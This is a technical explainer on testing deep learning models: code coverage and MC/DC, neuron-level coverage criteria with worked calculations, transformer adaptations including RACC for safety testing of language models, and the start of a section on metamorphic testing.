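# Black-box and white-box testing of deep learning models: coverage criteria, and why open test datasets miss deployment cases

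## Software testing terms, and what changes when the program is a neural network

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. Developers of deep learning models mostly do this by setting aside part of a labelled dataset, running the trained model on that part, and reporting the share of answers that match the labels. In many cases they do no other testing, according to *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022).

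When a model gets 99% of its test examples right, its developers still don't know how much of its behaviour the examples brought out, or whether the examples resemble what the model will meet in deployment. Software engineers have long had terms for such problems, and since 2017 they have been trying to apply them to neural networks. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, found 89 papers on one branch of this work.

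### Testing an ordinary program

A *test suite* is the set of inputs that testers run a program on. A *test oracle* is whatever they use to decide whether an output is right. It can be a stored answer, a rule, a comparison with another program, or a person who knows the right answer.

In *black-box testing* the tester works only with inputs and outputs, and picks the inputs from a description of what the program should do. In *white-box testing* the tester also uses the program's insides, which for ordinary software means the source code. *Gray-box testing* covers the cases in between, where the tester has, for example, the design documents but not the code. (People also call neural networks "black boxes" in a different sense, meaning that nobody can read off why they give the answers they give. A tester can have full white-box access to a network, down to the last number, and it will still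 be a black box in that other sense.)

The standard white-box measure is *code coverage*, the share of the code that a test suite has run. A *coverage criterion* is the rule that fixes what to count. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA document for aviation engineers, use a small example that reads like this in Python:

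```
if x > 1 and y == 0:
    z = z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1:
    z = z + 1
```

Suppose the programmer types `or` instead of `and` in the top line. Four possible tests give these final values of z:

| Input (x, y, z) | Correct program | Program with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 6) | 7 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | crash (division by zero) |

*Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once. The input (2, 0, 4) achieves this by itself but, as Hayhurst and colleagues point out, can't reveal the mistake. *Branch coverage*, called decision coverage in avionics, requires every decision to be true at least once and false at least once. Adding the input (1, 1, 1) achieves this, but the two programs still give the same output.

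*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is stricter. A condition is a single comparison such as `x > 1`, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. The inputs (2, 0, 4), (3, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 5) do this for both decisions in the program. Meeting the criterion required the tester to try `x > 1` true with `y == 0` false, and the reverse. These are the only cases in which `and` and `or` give different results, so the criterion led the tester to inputs that could reveal the mistake, even though no one suspected it.

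MC/DC trades thoroughness for fewer tests. Trying every combination of n inputs to a decision takes 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues consider a decision with 36 inputs and a machine that runs 100 tests a second. Trying every combination would take about 69 billion tests and nearly 22 years, whereas the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests. They also list two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne units. The smaller set of tests can miss mistakes. For the decision "A or B", three tests satisfy MC/DC, and a programmer who wrote "either A or B but not both" would pass all three.

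Aviation made these criteria compulsory. Under DO-178B, the main document developers followed to get airborne software approved in the United States, software at levels A to C needed statement coverage, levels A and B also needed decision coverage, and level A, the most critical, needed MC/DC as well. According to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, DO-178C replaced DO-178B in January 2012, and MC/DC is still obligatory for level A. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many respondents called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

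The part of this process that matters most for neural networks is how it uses coverage. Avionics engineers write their tests from the requirements, and only then measure how much code those tests ran. Code that never ran may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program does something nobody asked for. If engineers wrote tests from the code instead, a feature the programmer forgot would have no code and therefore no test, and coverage could still reach 100%. Hayhurst and colleagues dislike the phrase "white-box testing" because it hides the link to requirements.

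Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the outputs were right, so a tester with no oracle could run the four lines above and report full coverage. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), which extends coverage to systems that look up documents before answering, describes structural coverage as approximating how much behaviour the tests exercised, independent of correctness.

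### What a neural network is, for a tester's purposes

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is the *ReLU*, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

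$$u = b + \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad v = \max(0, u)$$

The result v is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) works through a toy network with two inputs and three neurons in the next layer. The neurons' weights are (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1), and the biases are zero. For the input (0, 1) the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. For the input (0, −1) the sums are −1, 2 and −1, so the activations are 0, 2 and 0.

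In *classification*, the task in most of the testing literature, the last layer has one neuron per class and the network's answer is the class with the largest value. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples, guided by *gradients*, which measure how much a result changes when one number changes slightly. (Training needs the gradients with respect to the weights. Several white-box testing methods use the same calculus with respect to the input, to work out how to alter an image so that the model behaves differently.)

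The examples normally come from one collection, which its makers or users split into a training set and a test set. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses Fashion-MNIST, among other datasets, for its exercises. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of articles from the retailer Zalando in ten classes, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing.

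### What does not carry over

Code coverage breaks down at once. In outline, the code that runs a ReLU network is this:

```
for W, b in layers:
    u = b + W @ v
    v = maximum(0, u)
```

Any input runs every line of the network's code, whether it is (0, 1), (0, −1) or a picture of static. The first test therefore brings code coverage to 100%, and later tests cannot raise it.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, including recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malware. They ran ten random inputs from the relevant test set through each network. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for all 15 networks, and most needed only one input to reach it. On the same inputs, *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test, was between 0.3% and 33.1%.

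Pei and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test suite is. The experiment shows that line coverage cannot distinguish one test suite from another, but it is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage. A measure can vary between test suites without being related to errors, as the average brightness of the test images does.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that MC/DC, a stricter code coverage criterion, is either trivial or intractable for a neural network, depending on the activation function. Tanh, a smooth curve that some networks use instead of the ReLU, has no branches, so there is nothing to cover. The ReLU can be treated as a branch ("if the sum is negative, return zero"), but then every neuron is a decision that depends on everything in the layers before it.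 The number of neurons can also be large, with 132,057 in total across the 15 networks of Pei and colleagues.

A trained network's behaviour comes from its weights rather than its code. Setting every weight to zero makes the network useless, yet its code is unchanged and its code coverage is still 100%. As Sun and colleagues put it, the flow of control does not represent the knowledge that the network acquired in training. That knowledge is in the weights, which are a long list of numbers without comments, whereas in an ordinary program someone wrote `y == 0` for a reason. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* uses this difference to argue against structural criteria for networks in general: engineers can't prescribe what a given neuron means and can only try to work it out afterwards, so covering neurons is less likely to be of direct benefit.

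The word *fault* becomes ambiguous for the same reason. In the four-line program, the fault is the mistyped `or`, and wrong outputs are its symptoms. A network has no such line to correct, so researchers use "fault" for a wrong output, or for a group of wrong outputs with a common cause. The choice can greatly change a result. Pei and colleagues warn that a tester can make tiny changes to one misclassified image to produce any number of misclassified images with the same root cause.

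Neural networks usually lack a written specification, because people train them for tasks that they can't write down as rules. Nobody can say in terms of pixel values what makes a picture a picture of a coat, for example. Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a deviation of the output from the expected result under the task's specification, but in practice that specification is usually a set of labelled examples. Avionics engineers check that their tests address each requirement before they measure coverage. Without a list of requirements, nobody can do this for a network, so a coverage score lacks the check it was meant to accompany. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes restoring the check for machines such as vehicles, by judging a test suite against the system's specifications and hazards. That can work where engineers can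 name the hazards, but it's much less clear what the list would contain for a general image classifier.

Labels also cost money, because a person has to say what each new test image shows. For some kinds of input, even an expert can't tell the right label by looking. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware, where a security professional may have to run a suspicious file in isolation to find out whether it is harmful. Because labels are expensive, test sets are small and people reuse them. The expense is also a large part of why coverage appeals to testers, who can compute it on unlabelled inputs.

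Most of the field has responded by keeping the idea of coverage and changing what is counted. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual analogy: running more statements improves the chance of finding a problem in the code, so tests of a network should exercise its neurons. Guo and colleagues state explicitly that this work rests on the assumption that higher coverage goes with a higher likelihood of uncovering errors. For program statements, part of this assumption follows from logic, since no test can expose a mistake in a line it never runs. But a neuron computes its sum on every input, whether or not the result exceeds the threshold for counting it as covered, so for networks the assumption needs evidence.

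### Test sets and the inputs of actual use

An *open dataset* is a publicly available labelled collection, such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object). When developers split such a collection at random into training and test sets, both sets come from the same source. The test score then estimates how well the model would do on more pictures from that source. Using the score to predict how well the model would do on a customer's photograph of a crumpled coat assumes that the photograph resembles those in the dataset.

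A system's *deployment distribution* is the set of inputs it receives in use, together with their frequencies. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives later. A change in frequencies alone can lower accuracy. For example, if a model is right 99% of the time on nine classes and 50% of the time on a tenth, it scores 94.1% on a test set with equal numbers of each class. If half of the inputs in use belong to the tenth class, its accuracy falls to 74.5%, even though the model and the appearance of the images have not changed.

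Ahuja and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The collected data may never have been good enough for the model to work in the real world, or it may have been good enough at first but become outdated as the world gradually changed. They also show that a small change to the input can cause an error. An image classifier distributed with PyTorch, a popular deep learning framework, correctly labels a photograph as a white shark but labels it "washbasin" when the photograph is flipped left to right.

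An *adversarial example*, unlike that mirror image, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Such inputs are especially useful in this literature because they don't need new labels. A barely altered photo of a shark still shows a shark, so any other answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore use adversarial examples as a proxy for "bugs" when they compare coverage criteria. This is convenient, but the errors a model makes under deliberate manipulation may not be the ones its users encounter.

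Two questions still need evidence. Does a test suite that scores higher on a coverage criterion also find more faults? And how well does a model that does well on a test set from an open dataset perform in deployment?

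## White-box coverage criteria and how each is computed

Every white-box coverage criterion turns the activations that a test suite produces into a score. The criteria differ in what they count, which may be single neurons, ranges of values, pairs of neurons or distances from the training data. A network with three hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) is small enough to compute most of them by hand:

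$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$y=h_1+h_2-0.5,\qquad \text{answer "yes" if } y>0$$

h1 + h2 is the gap between the two inputs, so the network outputs "yes" when they differ by more than 0.5. Neuron h3 has no effect on the output.

| Input | Sums before the ReLU | Activations h1, h2, h3 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | yes |
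| B = (0, 1) | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| C = (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | no |
| D = (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | no |
| E = (2, 0) | 2, −2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.5 | yes |

A, B and C serve as the training data for any criterion that needs it. They also make up the basic test suite, and D and E are extra tests.

### Neuron coverage

Write S for the test suite, N for the set of neurons, φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and t for the threshold. The neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues is then

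$$\mathrm{NC}(S)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \varphi(x,n)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in S\}|}{|N|}$$

At threshold 0, coverage is 1/3 with test A, 2/3 with A and B, and 3/3 with all three tests. The user chooses the threshold. At threshold 1, coverage with the same three tests is 0/3 because no activation exceeds 1.

Pei and colleagues count active neurons because a neuron that outputs zero doesn't affect the neurons after it. They illustrate the danger of low coverage with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Randomly chosen test pictures would rarely include a red nose. But full neuron coverage doesn't require one either, since a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car together activate both neurons. Likewise, A, B and C reach 100% coverage in the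 small network although none of them activates two neurons at once.

Sun and colleagues make a related complaint, that a few training inputs can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage. Most later criteria were meant to be harder to satisfy.

### Ranges and ranks

Neuron coverage counts any activation above the threshold the same, however large it is. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) instead record each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training data. They call the range between these two values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and they expect errors in both.

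*k-multisection coverage* measures how thoroughly the tests explore the inside of the range. It divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that some test reaches. With I(n, i) for the i-th section of neuron n:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(S,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i:\ \varphi(x,n)\in I(n,i)\ \text{for some}\ x\in S\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Every neuron in the small network has the training range [0, 1]. Dividing each range into four sections gives 12 sections in total. Tests A, B and C produce only activations of 0 or 1, so they reach only the bottom and top sections of each neuron's range, for a coverage of 6/12.

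The corner-case region has two measures. Let U be the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training value, and L the set that some test pushes below their lowest. *Strong-activation coverage* uses only the upper end, and *boundary coverage* uses both:

$$\mathrm{SNAC}(S)=\frac{|U|}{|N|},\qquad \mathrm{NBC}(S)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}$$

Test E raises h1 to 2, above its training range, while h3 stays at its upper limit of 1. Strong-activation coverage is therefore 1/3 and boundary coverage is 1/6. No test can bring boundary coverage above 3/6 here, because each neuron's lowest training value is 0 and a ReLU never outputs less than 0. In general, no test can push a ReLU neuron below its training range if the neuron output 0 for at least one training input.

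Ma and colleagues also proposed *top-k coverage*, which needs no training data. As *DeepGini* (2019) defines it, a test covers a neuron if the neuron's output is at least the k-th highest in its layer. With k = 1, tests A, B and C each cover a different neuron, so together they score 3/3. But D alone also scores 3/3, because all three neurons tie at zero. Such ties should matter less in a large layer, where more than k neurons are usually active. A variant, *top-k patterns*, counts how many different sets of top neurons the suite produces.

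Papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas, so readers have to check which one is meant. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) restates the DeepGauge criteria but counts a neuron as covered only if the tests reach every one of its sections. By that rule, A, B and C cover none of the three neurons, whereas the original formula gives them 50%. The survey also defines boundary coverage by the upper boundary alone, which Ma and colleagues call strong activation.

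### Pairs and combinations of neurons

None of the measures so far involves the connections between neurons. Sun and colleagues took MC/DC as their model. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions, whose separate effects the tests have to show. (Their definitions also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.)

A neuron's *sign* is +1 if its sum before the ReLU is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Two tests x and x′ give *sign-sign coverage* of neuron i and a neuron j in the next layer if

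$$\mathrm{sign}(i,x)\neq \mathrm{sign}(i,x'),\quad \mathrm{sign}(j,x)\neq \mathrm{sign}(j,x'),\quad \mathrm{sign}(p,x)=\mathrm{sign}(p,x')\ \text{for every other } p \text{ in } i\text{'s layer}$$

The score is the share of such neuron pairs that the suite covers.

For example, suppose a neuron is "on" when its activation is above zero. From test A to test D, h1 switches off, the other two hidden neurons stay off, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

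The exact definition gives an odd result for the same two tests. All the sums for D are zero, and zero counts as positive, so h1 is positive on both tests, while h2 changes sign because its sum goes from −1 to 0. So h2 counts as the neuron that changed the answer, although its activation is 0 on both tests. One of the worked examples of Sun and colleagues depends on the same convention. Exact zeros should be rare in a large trained network, but in this one they are the only way to change the sign of h1 or h2 alone, because the sum of h1 is always minus the sum of h2.

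Sign-sign coverage also differs from MC/DC in a way that has nothing to do with zeros. In an ordinary program, a condition is either true or false, so it can't affect the answer while it is held fixed, but a neuron whose sign is held fixed can still change its value and affect the answer. For example, when the input changes from (0.9, 0) to (0.8, 0.5), the sum of h3 goes from −0.1 to 0.3, h1 stays positive, h2 stays negative, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Sign-sign coverage counts this as h3 changing the answer, even though h3 isn't connected to the answer. The answer changed because h1 fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

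Sun and colleagues' other criteria also use the size of changes in neuron values. *Value-sign coverage* requires the later neuron to change sign while no neuron in the earlier layer does, and a user-supplied rule sets how much the earlier neuron's value must change. If the rule requires a change of at least 0.5, the inputs (1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5) satisfy it for h1, which falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while all hidden signs stay the same and the answer changes. *Sign-value* and *value-value* coverage replace the sign change in the later neuron with a sufficiently large change in its value.

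Another group of criteria ignores cause and effect and counts combinations of neuron states within a layer. If each neuron is either on or off, two neurons have four joint states, so the three pairs in the small network have 12. Tests A, B and C reach 9 of them, and E adds a tenth by turning on h1 and h3 together. At most 11 can be reached, because h1 and h2 can't both be on. This kind of criterion would require the clown's red nose, or another picture that turns on the same two neurons, but the number of joint states grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples.

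### Distance from the training data

Coverage counts give a tester little help in choosing between two inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others, which doesn't obviously make them better tests. The k-multisection coverage of a single input is 1/k if every neuron's activation falls inside its training range (test A gives 3/12), and lower if any fall outside. How far outside they fall doesn't affect the coverage.

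The remedy is to measure how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses during training. The list of activations for an input is its *activation trace*, written α(x). The hidden layer's trace for E is (2, 0, 1).

*Distance-based surprise* compares two distances. The top one runs from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class, which belongs to some training input a. The bottom one runs from a to the nearest training trace in any other class, belonging to b:

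$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(a)\|}{\|\alpha(a)-\alpha(b)\|}$$

The network classifies E as "yes". The nearest "yes" trace to E's is A's, at a distance of √2, and the nearest "no" trace to A's is C's, also √2 away, so the surprise of E is 1. The input (3, −1), with trace (4, 0, 1), has a surprise of about 2.24. Strong-activation coverage doesn't distinguish these two inputs, because each gives 1/3 on its own.

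The ratio only makes sense if there are classes. For tasks such as predicting a steering angle, Kim and colleagues use *likelihood-based surprise*. They put a small bell curve K around every training trace, average the curves to estimate how common the new trace is, and take the negative logarithm, so that rare traces get high values. With T for the training set:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}K\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(z)\big)\right)$$

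To keep this affordable they use a single layer and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary.

Either kind of surprise gives a number per input. *Surprise coverage* turns these numbers into a score for a suite by dividing the values from 0 up to a limit U into n equal buckets and reporting the share that contain at least one test:

$$\mathrm{SC}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{i:\ \mathrm{surprise}(x)\in\left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\,U\tfrac{i}{n}\right]\ \text{for some } x\in S\right\}\right|$$

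The limit is there because surprise has no maximum, and extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs.

The score depends a good deal on the limit U. D has a surprise of about 0.71 and E has a surprise of 1. With U = 2 and four buckets, both fall in the second bucket and the score is 1/4. With U = 1, they fall in different buckets and the score is 2/4. The input (3, −1) has a surprise above both limits, so it doesn't raise the score in either case. Each input has only one surprise value, so a suite needs at least n tests to cover n buckets, whereas a single test of an ordinary program can cover many statements.

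### The neurons behind a decision

A criterion that counts all neurons gives h3 the same weight as h1. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *NPC* that nobody knows whether activating one more neuron means the network has decided in a new way. Their *neuron path coverage* uses only the neurons that contributed most to the output.

Xie and colleagues find the neurons that matter most to a prediction by *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method for explaining a network's answers. The method divides the output value of the predicted class among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The shares in each layer add up to the output value. In each layer, Xie and colleagues select the neurons with the largest positive shares until their sum exceeds a fraction α of the output value. The selected neurons from all layers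 form the input's *critical decision path*.

In the small network, h1 makes the only positive contribution to the answer for A, and h2 makes the only one for B. In the hidden layer, the paths are therefore {h1} and {h2}, neither of which contains h3.

The steps from paths to coverage are these:

1. Compute the path of every training input.
2. Within each class, sort the paths into k groups of similar ones.
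3. Merge each group into one abstract path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of the group.
4. Compare the path of each new test with the abstract paths of its predicted class, one layer at a time.

For one layer, with s for the neurons on the test's path and ŝ for those on the abstract path, the similarity is

$$J=\frac{|s\cap\hat s|}{|s\cup\hat s|}$$

Xie and colleagues divide the similarity range from 0 to 1 into m buckets. With c classes and L layers, there are c·k·L·m buckets, and *structure-based* path coverage is the share that the suite reaches. An *activation-based* version measures how far the test's activations along the abstract path are from those of the training input with the most similar path.

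With A and B in separate groups, test E adds nothing to the structure-based score, because its path is {h1}, the same as A's. The activation-based score can still increase, because h1 is now 2 rather than 1. If A and B share a group, each neuron appears in only half of the paths, so the abstract path would be empty at every value of β that Xie and colleagues tried (0.6 to 0.9).

They report that setting the neurons on the critical paths to zero changed the network's predictions in 98.9% of cases on average, which supports the claim that the paths matter to the decisions. But the figure partly reflects how they tuned the method, because they looked for values of α, β and k at which removing the path changes many predictions and removing the other neurons changes few.

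### NLC and the covariance of a layer

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) reject the comparison between a neuron and a program statement. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the model's answer, and the outputs of neurons in the same layer are often correlated. Sorting these outputs into "on" and "off" or into buckets also discards information. The paper's criterion, *NLC* (neural coverage), is computed over whole layers and does not use buckets.

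It starts from the *variance* of each neuron, which measures how widely its activations spread over the test suite, and the *covariance* of each pair of neurons, which is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For neurons i and j, with E for the average over the suite:

$$\sigma_{ij}=\mathrm{E}\big[(h_i-\mathrm{E}[h_i])(h_j-\mathrm{E}[h_j])\big]$$

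When i = j this is the variance. NLC adds up the absolute values of all these numbers in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons m in that layer, and sums over the layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC}(S)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\sigma_{ij}|$$

For A, B and C, each hidden neuron is 1 on one test and 0 on the other two. Its average is 1/3 and its variance is 2/9. Two different neurons are never active together, so each covariance is −1/9. The three variances and six covariance entries have absolute values that sum to 12/9, and dividing by 9 gives

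$$\mathrm{NLC}=\frac{1}{9}\left(3\cdot\frac{2}{9}+6\cdot\frac{1}{9}\right)=\frac{4}{27}\approx 0.148$$

for the hidden layer. Unlike the earlier scores, this is not a share of anything, and there is no value that means "fully covered".

NLC can also drop when the suite grows. If C appears twice, for example, the value drops to 5/36, or about 0.139. Code coverage never drops when a tester adds a test, and a program that searches for new tests needs a measure of whether each one helped. Yuan and colleagues therefore update the value only when it increases.

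The result can then depend on the order of the tests. If A and B come first, NLC for the hidden layer is 1/9. Adding D would lower it to 2/27, so the update rule leaves D out and the value stays at 1/9. If D comes first, then A, then B, every addition raises the value and it ends at 2/27. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the version with this rule as a separate criterion, NLC+, and identifies its sensitivity to order as a source of randomness.

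### Requirements and cost

Most of these criteria need only the activations, which a program can record while the network runs. Yuan and colleagues call such criteria "gray-box" and reserve "white-box" for methods that need weights or gradients, such as neuron path coverage. The table follows Ren and colleagues' analysis of the computing resources each criterion needs, where they give one.

| Criterion | Needs besides test activations | Settings | Computation grows with |
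|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | nothing | threshold | tests × neurons |
| k-multisection | training data | k | tests × k × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| Boundary, strong activation | training data | none | tests × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| Top-k | nothing | k | sorting every layer for every test |
| Sign-sign | signs of the sums | none | pairs of tests × neurons² |
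| Surprise coverage | training data | layer, limit, number of buckets | tests × training inputs × neurons |
| Neuron path | training data and weights | α, β, k, number of buckets | a backward pass for every training and test input |
| NLC | nothing (training data optional) | none | tests × the square of each layer's width |

On ImageNet, with about a million training images, Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to compute distance-based surprise coverage for a single test set. Criteria that they could update with little computation after each input took a few minutes. They left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because comparing every neuron with the others was infeasible in a modern network.

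Calculating coverage is slow partly because of how the criteria are programmed. The published code for earlier criteria used loops, and calculating coverage took over 80% of the testing time. Yuan and colleagues rewrote the calculations as matrix operations, which made them more than 100 times faster.

Neuron coverage depends on the chosen threshold, and better code can't change that. Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 correctly classified texts per task through Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Average neuron coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. On BERT, an older and much smaller language model, it was 100% at the lowest threshold. So a coverage percentage can't be interpreted without its threshold, and a threshold that distinguishes test suites on one model may be useless on another.

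### What changes in a transformer

The criteria above come mostly from work on image classifiers. Today's language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers contain *attention* modules, which update each token's numbers with information from other tokens, and *feed-forward* modules, which apply the same small network to each token separately. To generate text, a transformer produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next.

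A tester must therefore decide what counts as a neuron. Ren and colleagues count the attention module's outputs, both before and after their final recombination, and the feed-forward module's intermediate and final values. They leave out the intermediate values that attention uses to determine which tokens are relevant to one another.

Each of these neurons has a separate activation for every token, whereas a neuron in the three-neuron example had one per test. Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, which gives a stable value for the whole text and takes little computation. However, averaging can hide brief activity. A neuron that outputs 1 on one token and 0 on nine others has an average of 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.25 it counts as uncovered. It would count as covered if the highest value were used instead. In a long text, averaging could leave a neuron uncovered even if it responds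 strongly to a single word.

Some criteria are also hard to compute for large networks. NLC stores a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, so a layer of 4,000 neurons requires 16 million numbers. Ren and colleagues ruled out combination coverage because the computation it requires grows exponentially, and dropped top-k and sign-sign coverage because they required too much computation compared with the rest. The criteria they kept include *causality-aware coverage*, the share of connections between neurons in adjacent layers for which the test data show a dependence after discounting the influence of other neurons. They computed it on only three layers to keep the computation manageable.

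Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use top-k coverage in *RACC* but consider k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage intractable for large language models, because these criteria need activation ranges from the full training set. However, Ren and colleagues computed all three on Llama 2 after fine-tuning it (training it further) on datasets for particular language tasks, which gave them training sets of manageable size. This suggests that the main difficulty is the size of the original training set rather than the number of neurons. A tester who has a general chat model and no such smaller dataset still faces this difficulty.

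### RACC: directions instead of neurons

Wei and colleagues also raise a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. They want to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, including *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around its safety training), but most neurons have little to do with refusal. A harmless prompt on a new subject activates new neurons and raises neuron coverage without testing safety.

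RACC, short for representation-aware coverage criteria, measures coverage along directions in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To find suitable ones, Wei and colleagues ran a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the activations h(x) in layers 15 to 18 of 32. They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept 64 directions per layer. The score of a new prompt x on direction v_j is

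$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

where μ₀ is the average activation over the calibration set. Where they had thousands of neurons to examine, they now have 64 numbers.

In the three-neuron network, if A and B are the calibration set, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the only direction of variation is (1, −1, 0)/√2. A scores 0.71, B scores −0.71, E scores 1.41, and C scores 0. C completed the suite under neuron coverage, but RACC ignores h3 because the calibration inputs don't vary in it.

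Wei and colleagues describe f_j as a magnitude, but their formula can give negative values. The sign is arbitrary because principal component analysis finds a line without determining which direction along it is positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula as written counts A but not B. Reversing the direction would count B but not A, and using the absolute value would count both.

From the scores Wei and colleagues compute six measures. The last column gives the settings they used.

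| Measure | What it is the share of | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | directions j with f_j(x) > ε for some prompt | ε = 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | directions among the k strongest for some prompt | k = 2 |
| Feature intensity coverage | intervals of the scores that some prompt reaches, averaged over directions | 10 intervals |
| Semantic cluster coverage | groups of calibration prompts that are the nearest group to some test prompt | 32 groups |
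| Pairwise concept coverage | pairs of directions that both exceed ε on the same prompt | ε = 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | groups with a test prompt that is nearest to them but farther than δ from their centre | δ = 8.0 |

Most of these criteria have an older counterpart. The feature measures in the top three rows apply neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage to directions instead of neurons. Pairwise concept coverage is a form of combination coverage, and it is practical to compute because 64 directions have only 2,016 pairs. Wei and colleagues based cluster boundary coverage on the idea of surprise.

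Calling the directions "safety concepts" is an assumption, because the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, and they may differ in length or subject as well as in the kind of harm. Wei and colleagues have some evidence that the directions are specific to harmful requests. When they added harmless prompts to a suite from SorryBench, a collection of harmful prompts, their six measures rose by 0.76% on average over three models, while five neuron-level criteria rose by 21.56%. However, the calibration prompts came from the same collections as the harmful test prompts, while the harmless prompts came from a different dataset, Alpaca, so some of the gap may reflect differences in style between the datasets rather than harmfulness.

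## Black-box methods: judging and selecting tests without looking inside the model

A tester who can't see a model's activations still has to choose inputs and judge the outputs. Judging is often harder, because nobody has recorded the right answer for most inputs outside a labelled dataset. Ahuja and colleagues call this the oracle problem and describe two remedies from ordinary software testing.

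### Metamorphic testing

In *metamorphic testing* the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the method to self-driving cars, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 0.83, but sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a program that returns 0.738 for 0.83 must return −0.738 for −0.83. A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. If p is the program, f a change to the input and g the matching change to the output, the relation is

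$$p(f(x)) = g(p(x))\quad\text{for every input } x$$

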